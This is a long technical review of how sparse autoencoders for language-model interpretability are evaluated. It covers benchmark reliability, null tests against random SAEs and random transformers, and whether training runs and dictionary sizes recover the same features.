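SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent and the best is 90 per cent, the score is 0.5.

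Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is the concept-erasure test described at the beginning of this report. Ablating the N latents that matter most for one concept should lower the accuracy of only that concept's classifier. If the "dentist" classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy falls by an average of 2, the score is 0.18. SCR and TPP both measure what a classifier can read from the activation, so neither shows whether the language model itself uses the latents.

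The remaining test, unlearning, sets latents associated with biology to negative values and checks whether the model forgets dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge. The test is meaningful on only one of the existing question sets, because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the others.

### The case of Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries inside its full dictionary. For example, the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768 must each reconstruct the activation on their own, and the training loss adds up the three errors. This should reduce absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not, the smallest dictionary has to represent the S in "short" without the "short" latent.

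Karvonen and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did slightly worse on loss recovered than TopK SAEs, which set the number of active latents for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which set it for a batch of tokens. Wider dictionaries improved loss recovered for every kind of SAE but worsened SCR for most. They also worsened absorption for every kind, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

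They conclude that a better position on the sparsity-fidelity curve doesn't reliably lead to better results elsewhere. Several of the other designs aimed to improve reconstruction, but their scores on the remaining tests barely differed. Better reconstruction may not have improved the latents, or it may have improved them in ways that the tests were too noisy to detect.

### Running the same test twice

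In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who helped develop *SAEBench*, examined six of its evaluations. One is sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 classification tasks instead of the original five datasets. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The variation in the table is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their average. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

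| Test | Average score | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

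For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. An SAE that scores 0.15 would appear 60 per cent better than this one, but the difference could be due to chance. With 10 latents, the variation is 39 per cent. Three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama, gave similar results.

RAVEL's combined score is stable because its cause and isolation parts offset each other. Each part had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. So runs that changed the intended fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more often, by almost the same amount.

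### Following scores through training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's combined score improved throughout. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents but rose with 10 or fewer. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every number of latents, and for both Matryoshka SAEs at 50 or more. A researcher who relied on the falling scores would conclude that training makes an SAE worse.

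Training may actually make an SAE worse in some respects. Chanin's earlier work with Garriga-Alonso showed that reconstruction can improve while latents become mixtures of features. A score that falls during training is therefore a warning sign, but only data with known features can show whether the problem lies in the score or the SAE.

On many tests, differences between the four SAEs were also hard to distinguish from the fluctuation in scores from one checkpoint to the next. The spread between the SAEs was 14 times this fluctuation for squared error, 5 to 7 times for sae-probes, and 1.8 times for automated interpretation. For RAVEL's cause and isolation scores taken separately, the spread was no larger than the fluctuation.

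These SAEs were deliberately very different. In a harder test, Chanin compared four Matryoshka designs that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries they sampled at each training step, and trained each with three random seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores had more than a fifth of their variance explained by the design, a share that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the fraction of latents in use. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

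Even among the scores that gave consistent results, the best design depended on the score. The design with one sampled dictionary did best on the reconstruction measures for every seed, while the design with two always did best on sae-probes with five latents. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores with a usable signal was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. *SAEBench* can therefore separate kinds of SAE that differ a lot, but it is a poor guide to the small changes researchers usually test.

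### Checking against known features

For the third test, Chanin used the synthetic model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known features. Some features are much more common than others, and about two-thirds form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model.

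The audit trained 35 SAEs of five kinds on these activations, each with 4,096 latents. To measure true quality, it paired every decoder direction with a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. A good test should rank the SAEs in nearly the same order as this average does. The table gives the rank correlations for TPP and SCR on features common enough for the SAEs to learn.

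| Latents ablated | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | +0.65 |
| 100 | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | +0.60 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents, the usual setting, TPP was unrelated to true quality. It did better with 500, but its correlation was higher still (0.71) on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, so it seems to measure something other than true quality. SCR did well with 10 latents but ranked the SAEs in almost reverse order with 500. Even with 10, an SAE with exactly the right directions and values scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with true quality also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features were active, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

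Sparse probing did better. With 16 latents, its correlation with true quality was 0.87 on concepts that combined two or three features. The correlation fell to 0.49 on single features, because probes identified them with more than 99 per cent accuracy on nearly every SAE, even though the SAEs' average cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretation and RAVEL can't be tested this way, because automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model.

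Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. But sae-probes doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote some other latent's direction, its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretation score at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, its SCR score from 0.208 to about zero, and its TPP score from 0.046 to 0.004. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, then of the six evaluations, only RAVEL would still detect a wrong decoder.

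### Which Matryoshka advantages survive?

TPP scores are weak evidence for the Matryoshka design. Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20 latents, and at that setting the score varied by 36 per cent between runs on one Gemma Scope SAE.

SCR is harder to dismiss because the Matryoshka SAEs' margin over other designs was around 30 to 40 per cent, far more than the variation between runs, and because SCR with few latents tracked true quality in the main synthetic model. But in Chanin's training runs, SCR with 20 latents fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs and hardly changed for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. Longer training therefore favours the Matryoshka design in this comparison mainly because the BatchTopK scores drop. The Matryoshka advantage was also absent on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and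 similar concepts less well.

Matryoshka SAEs had at most a small lead on sparse probing. On the benchmark's web page, Karvonen and colleagues describe them as only near the best on this test and add that their improvements may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries. When the probe used one latent, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest.

The advantages on RAVEL and absorption have better support. RAVEL's combined score is repeatable and can separate even similar SAEs. The audit left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault, but the advantage on it was large, and the nested training gives a reason to expect it. So Matryoshka SAEs with large dictionaries and a moderate L0 probably do have less absorption and let researchers change single facts more cleanly. But the evidence on absorption comes entirely from the first letters of words, and it doesn't show that the latents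 are closer to the model's features in general.

### Simpler methods on practical tasks

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods without a dictionary beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. For example, deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well against the kind of bias that SCR targets.

For classification, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe trained directly on the activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever is in the error term. An SAE can help only by arranging the information so that a classifier learns it more easily. This might happen when there are few labelled examples, since a classifier limited to a few latents is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

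Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on the 113 tasks that sae-probes later adopted. They made the tasks harder by using fewer examples, adding wrong labels, and testing on data unlike the training data. Classifiers on latents did not consistently beat ordinary probes in any of these conditions. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, and for classifying whole passages, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for tasks like these, which agrees with the main finding of *SAEBench*.

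Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data because they used new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the full activation performed almost perfectly and the SAE classifiers did worse, although the team had expected classifiers on interpretable latents to rely less on accidental features of the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. When a simple method is nearly perfect, a task can show that SAEs are unnecessary for it, but a better SAE has little room to improve on that method.

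*AxBench* (2025) found that two simple methods beat SAEs at steering, which means making a model bring a given concept into its answers. It pairs ordinary responses to an instruction with responses to the same instruction that include the concept, and a language model judges the steered output. One of the two methods is to ask for the concept in the prompt. The other, difference-in-means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

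### Choosing better latents

The *AxBench* result depends on which latent represents each concept. Researchers usually choose a latent by its label, which describes what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that most of the gap disappears if they choose by the latent's influence on the output, and that what activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients picked the best steering latent far more often than activation statistics did.

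Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and their SAEs scored close to the benchmark's reference method, which adapts the model's weights with LoRA. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. An SAE often splits one concept among several latents, and the paper suggests including those whose directions are similar to a linear probe's for the concept, because they tend to steer about equally well.

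These replies show that *AxBench* underestimated the dictionaries, which contained better directions than its selection method found. They are weaker evidence for using SAEs, because a researcher with enough labelled examples to select a latent could use the same examples to compute a difference-in-means direction or train a probe, without first training a dictionary.

### Looking for unknown concepts

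In all these comparisons, the researcher names a concept beforehand and looks for a way to detect or change it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that such tasks are the wrong place to look for an SAE's advantage. A probe needs labels for a concept, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without needing labels. An auditor could search the list for something that unexpectedly biases a model's answers, and a medical researcher could search it for a pattern in patient records that predicts an outcome.

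Given this distinction, the negative results don't necessarily apply to discovery, but SAEs may still not be the best tool for it. In one auditing game, where teams looked for a model's hidden flaw, the simpler method of searching text by meaning was a strong alternative. Comparisons like this are also harder to score, because a method may find real concepts that the organisers didn't plant.

### Useful and faithful SAEs can be different ones

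A faithful SAE can do badly on a practical task if the task's concept isn't one of the model's features. Suppose a model represents capital L and small l separately, an SAE has one latent for each, and the task is to recognise the letter in either form. If half of the test examples contain the letter, with the two forms equally common, a classifier limited to one latent finds only half of them and is right 75 per cent of the time. The same classifier would be right 100 per cent of the time with a less faithful SAE that merges the two forms into one latent. A classifier that used two latents would be right every time with either SAE.

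An unfaithful SAE can also be useful. The Gemma Scope SAE with shuffled decoder directions would classify texts as well as the original, even though its reconstructions are wrong. When an SAE is used for discovery, a latent may only need to suggest a hypothesis. If it leads a medical researcher to a phrase in patient records that predicts an illness, the researcher can confirm this in new records, and the result holds whether or not the language model used that latent's direction.

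## Do trained SAEs score higher than random ones, and do training runs agree?

A high score is evidence of meaningful latents only if an SAE without them would score lower. Researchers check this with null tests, which run the same evaluation on an SAE that is partly random or on one trained on an untrained model. They also train several SAEs on the same activations and compare their latents, which should match if every run found the model's true features.

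### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues, first tests SAEs on artificial activations. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with varying coefficients. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data, and compared each true direction with the nearest decoder direction.

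When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. In that version, all four SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

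The SAEs mainly found the most common features, so these percentages understate how much of the data the SAEs covered. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. TopK is still far ahead when measured by feature activity, but explained variance doesn't show the gap.

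The artificial activations are hard to decode even for an SAE with the right directions. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the inner product between the activation and an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would have an inner product above 1, which is typical of an active feature. However, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that an SAE can still learn the directions.

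Explained variance was a better guide to feature recovery on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated, so how misleading good reconstruction can be depends on the data. With 20 active latents, the four SAE types ranked in the same order by explained variance and by recovery, from TopK (90 per cent of the variance and an average cosine of 0.64) down to Matryoshka (77 per cent and 0.31).

### SAEs with random parts

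For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts were random. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and three kinds of restriction:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay at random values, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

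They report that these SAEs match ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL. But the interpretation and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

A soft-frozen direction is less random than it sounds. If s is the starting direction, a direction at the limit has the form

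d = 0.8·s + 0.6·v

where v can be any direction perpendicular to s. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random s is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore point v almost exactly at the feature, which gives the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Several latents can do better together, because their random parts partly cancel. The sum of four latents with the same v and different starts has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature.

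Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. So a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't point exactly at a chosen feature, but it can point partly towards it.

They also tightened the limit, which reduces how much training can change the decoder. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. A minimum cosine of 1 means the decoder is frozen.

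| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | no limit | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit rises to 0.95. But the editing score drops sharply when the directions can't move at all, which suggests that the small learned part accounted for much of that score. With a frozen encoder, the editing score was 0.64. Neither kind of SAE with fully frozen parts matched the ordinary SAE on editing.

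Results from the other two layers add little, because the ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing there. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, since it never makes the intended change but leaves every other fact unchanged. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder failed to train on Llama. It explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE.

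Probing doesn't use the decoder, so freezing the decoder is a weak null test for it. Freezing the encoder is a better test. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so random latents achieve more than half of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. The probe uses the best of 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

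Automated interpretation separates random encoders from trained ones more clearly. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90.

Across all layers and variants, ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. The claim that random SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong, but a good probing score by itself is weak evidence of meaningful latents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each metric.

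### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these random versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random ones. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector as the embedding each time a token occurred, so the embedding carried no information about the token.

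To score a latent's label, a language model judged whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap was wider in small models. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random versions. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

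A random network can have interpretable latents because text itself is sparse, as each position contains one token out of tens of thousands. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum, x = Dz, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse coefficients z stay the same. Real layers aren't linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs also seem to preserve sparse structure, and may even add to it. An SAE on an untrained transformer can therefore have a latent for the word "often" with an accurate label. This means an SAE's interpretability score isn't evidence that training put a feature in the model.

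Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models, this number tended to grow from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it mostly stayed at one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores don't show whether SAEs learn more from trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so.

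Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their interpretability scores, which is consistent with the wider gap in small models. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike words, don't necessarily occur sparsely in the input.

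*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trained model from a random one by checking whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same latents. Many latents recurred in nearly every run on GPT-2, but few did on a randomly initialised copy, even though SAEs trained on that copy could still get high interpretability scores.

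### Do two training runs find the same latents?

SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order can still differ if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used a matching algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

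Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs agreed more when they were trained longer, and less when they had more latents or more latents active per token. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

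Latents without a match tended to have less accurate labels, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

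Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent is to recur by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction. About 10 per cent were unstable, with a similar direction in at most 5 per cent of runs. The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of runs, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller SAEs trained on a different model and required only the decoder directions to match.

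Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The labels of unstable latents also referred more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

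An SAE can reconstruct better but be less stable across training runs. At a similar L0, a ReLU SAE had 81 per cent stable latents and explained 83 per cent of the variance, while a TopK SAE had 52 per cent stable latents and explained 89 per cent. Better reconstruction may come partly from latents that other runs would not reproduce.

Starting from the same initial values can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that many of one SAE's decoder directions were still close to their starting values when it had reached most of its final explained variance. Two SAEs with the same starting directions may therefore agree partly because training changed those directions little.

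### Different directions in the same subspace

Two training runs can learn different directions to describe the same part of an activation. Suppose the model uses a plane in which no direction is special. One SAE might have latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each also has latents in the opposite directions, so that its coefficients never need to be negative. Both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane, but the highest cosine between a latent from one and a latent from the other is 0.71.

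Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced something similar with known features, generating 80 in random directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs partly agreed on where the plane was.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run also lay mostly in the same subspace as those of other runs. However, that subspace was large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A subspace of that size contains more than half of the squared length of a typical random direction. The result is consistent with runs learning different directions within a shared subspace, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

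Li found another reason for disagreement by transferring attribution graphs from one SAE to another trained from a different seed. Much of the graph disappeared when each SAE kept only its own active latents. The second SAE had latents with usable directions for the missing part, but didn't select them because they fell just below the TopK cutoff.

### SAEs of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger SAEs approach a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose members can't be broken down further. They compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one.

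If adding the latent improves the reconstruction, the latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. For example, if the activation contains 2 units of a feature and both SAEs reconstruct them, the combined reconstruction contains 4. Leask and colleagues found latents of both kinds. The latents that improved the reconstruction show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and the others tended to resemble one or more latents in the smaller SAE.

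A latent in a small SAE often splits into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for a type of encoded text may become separate latents for its letters and digits. A larger SAE can also combine latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

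Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It represented the direction of a latent for "Einstein" as a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. They conclude that many latents aren't basic units, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

However, this evidence is only about geometry. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to those for scientists and Germany because it uses all three in similar ways. Testing whether the model builds "Einstein" from the other features would require changing those features and measuring the effect on later layers.

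### When is there only one possible dictionary?

Mathematicians call this question identifiability and have studied it for decades. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M features, with positive coefficients. It proves that, under two conditions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can reproduce all the activations, except one that lists the same features in a different order.

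One condition is that no combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out. If two different sets of K coefficients gave the same activation, subtracting one set from the other would produce such a combination. The two-dimensional example from the beginning fails this condition. It had two descriptions of the same vector, 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ and 2.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₃, and their difference is

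−0.6·d₁ + 1·d₂ − 0.8·d₃ = (0, 0)

The other condition is that every set of K features occurs together somewhere, with coefficients that vary enough relative to each other. The colours and shapes fail this condition if no object has two colours and every coefficient is 1. If the coefficients for "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single "blue square" latent can't replace them, because it can't reproduce both 2·blue + 1·square and 1·blue + 2·square.

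When both conditions hold, the theorem also shows that no dictionary of any size can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

A real SAE is only approximate and probably has fewer latents than the model has features. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions and with the right sparsity, a dictionary close to the best possible for its size recovers the most common features. A larger one should recover those and some rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents:

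- About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15 per cent.
- In three hierarchies, such as places within larger places, the two largest sizes recovered both general and specific concepts best. Some general latents disappeared as the SAE grew and returned when it grew further.

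These results count against the view that latents simply become more specific as SAEs grow, but not against Leask and colleagues' finding that some latents split or combine. The models studied produce text embeddings, so the figures may not hold for activations inside a model that predicts tokens. The theory predicts that latents persist across SAE sizes, but SAEs could also agree for other reasons.

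Even a unique best dictionary is of little use if training doesn't find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with equally common features, the features could occur in any combination, yet three of the four SAE types recovered almost none of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, which is close to linear, is probably too simple to compute the sparse codes that the mathematical guarantees describe. It also says that nobody knows whether real SAEs' dictionaries meet the guarantees' conditions on directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites two recent results that apply more directly to SAEs, but one requires extremely sparse features with no positive inner product between any two of their directions, and the other uses an approximate loss that is valid only when features are sparse enough.

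### Why two different dictionaries can both be right

Two SAEs can learn different latents even when every latent in both matches a real feature of the model. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE learns 32,768 of them at random. Each latent has about a 33 per cent chance of appearing in the other SAE, which is close to the agreement Paulo and Belrose found on Llama. The two SAEs could also differ because they represent the same plane with different directions, or the same objects at different levels of detail.

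Training runs could disagree just as much if most latents were wrong, so we can't tell from the percentage which explanation is right. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct either, because SAEs with the same design can make the same mistakes. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that training moves an SAE away from the correct directions when its L0 is below the true L0, and this applies to every seed.

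Disagreement between runs does matter for claims about what a model lacks. If an auditor finds no latent for deception in one SAE, an SAE from another run might still contain one. Training more SAEs reduces this risk but may not remove it, because Paulo and Belrose's trend suggests that each new run would still add latents that no earlier run had found.
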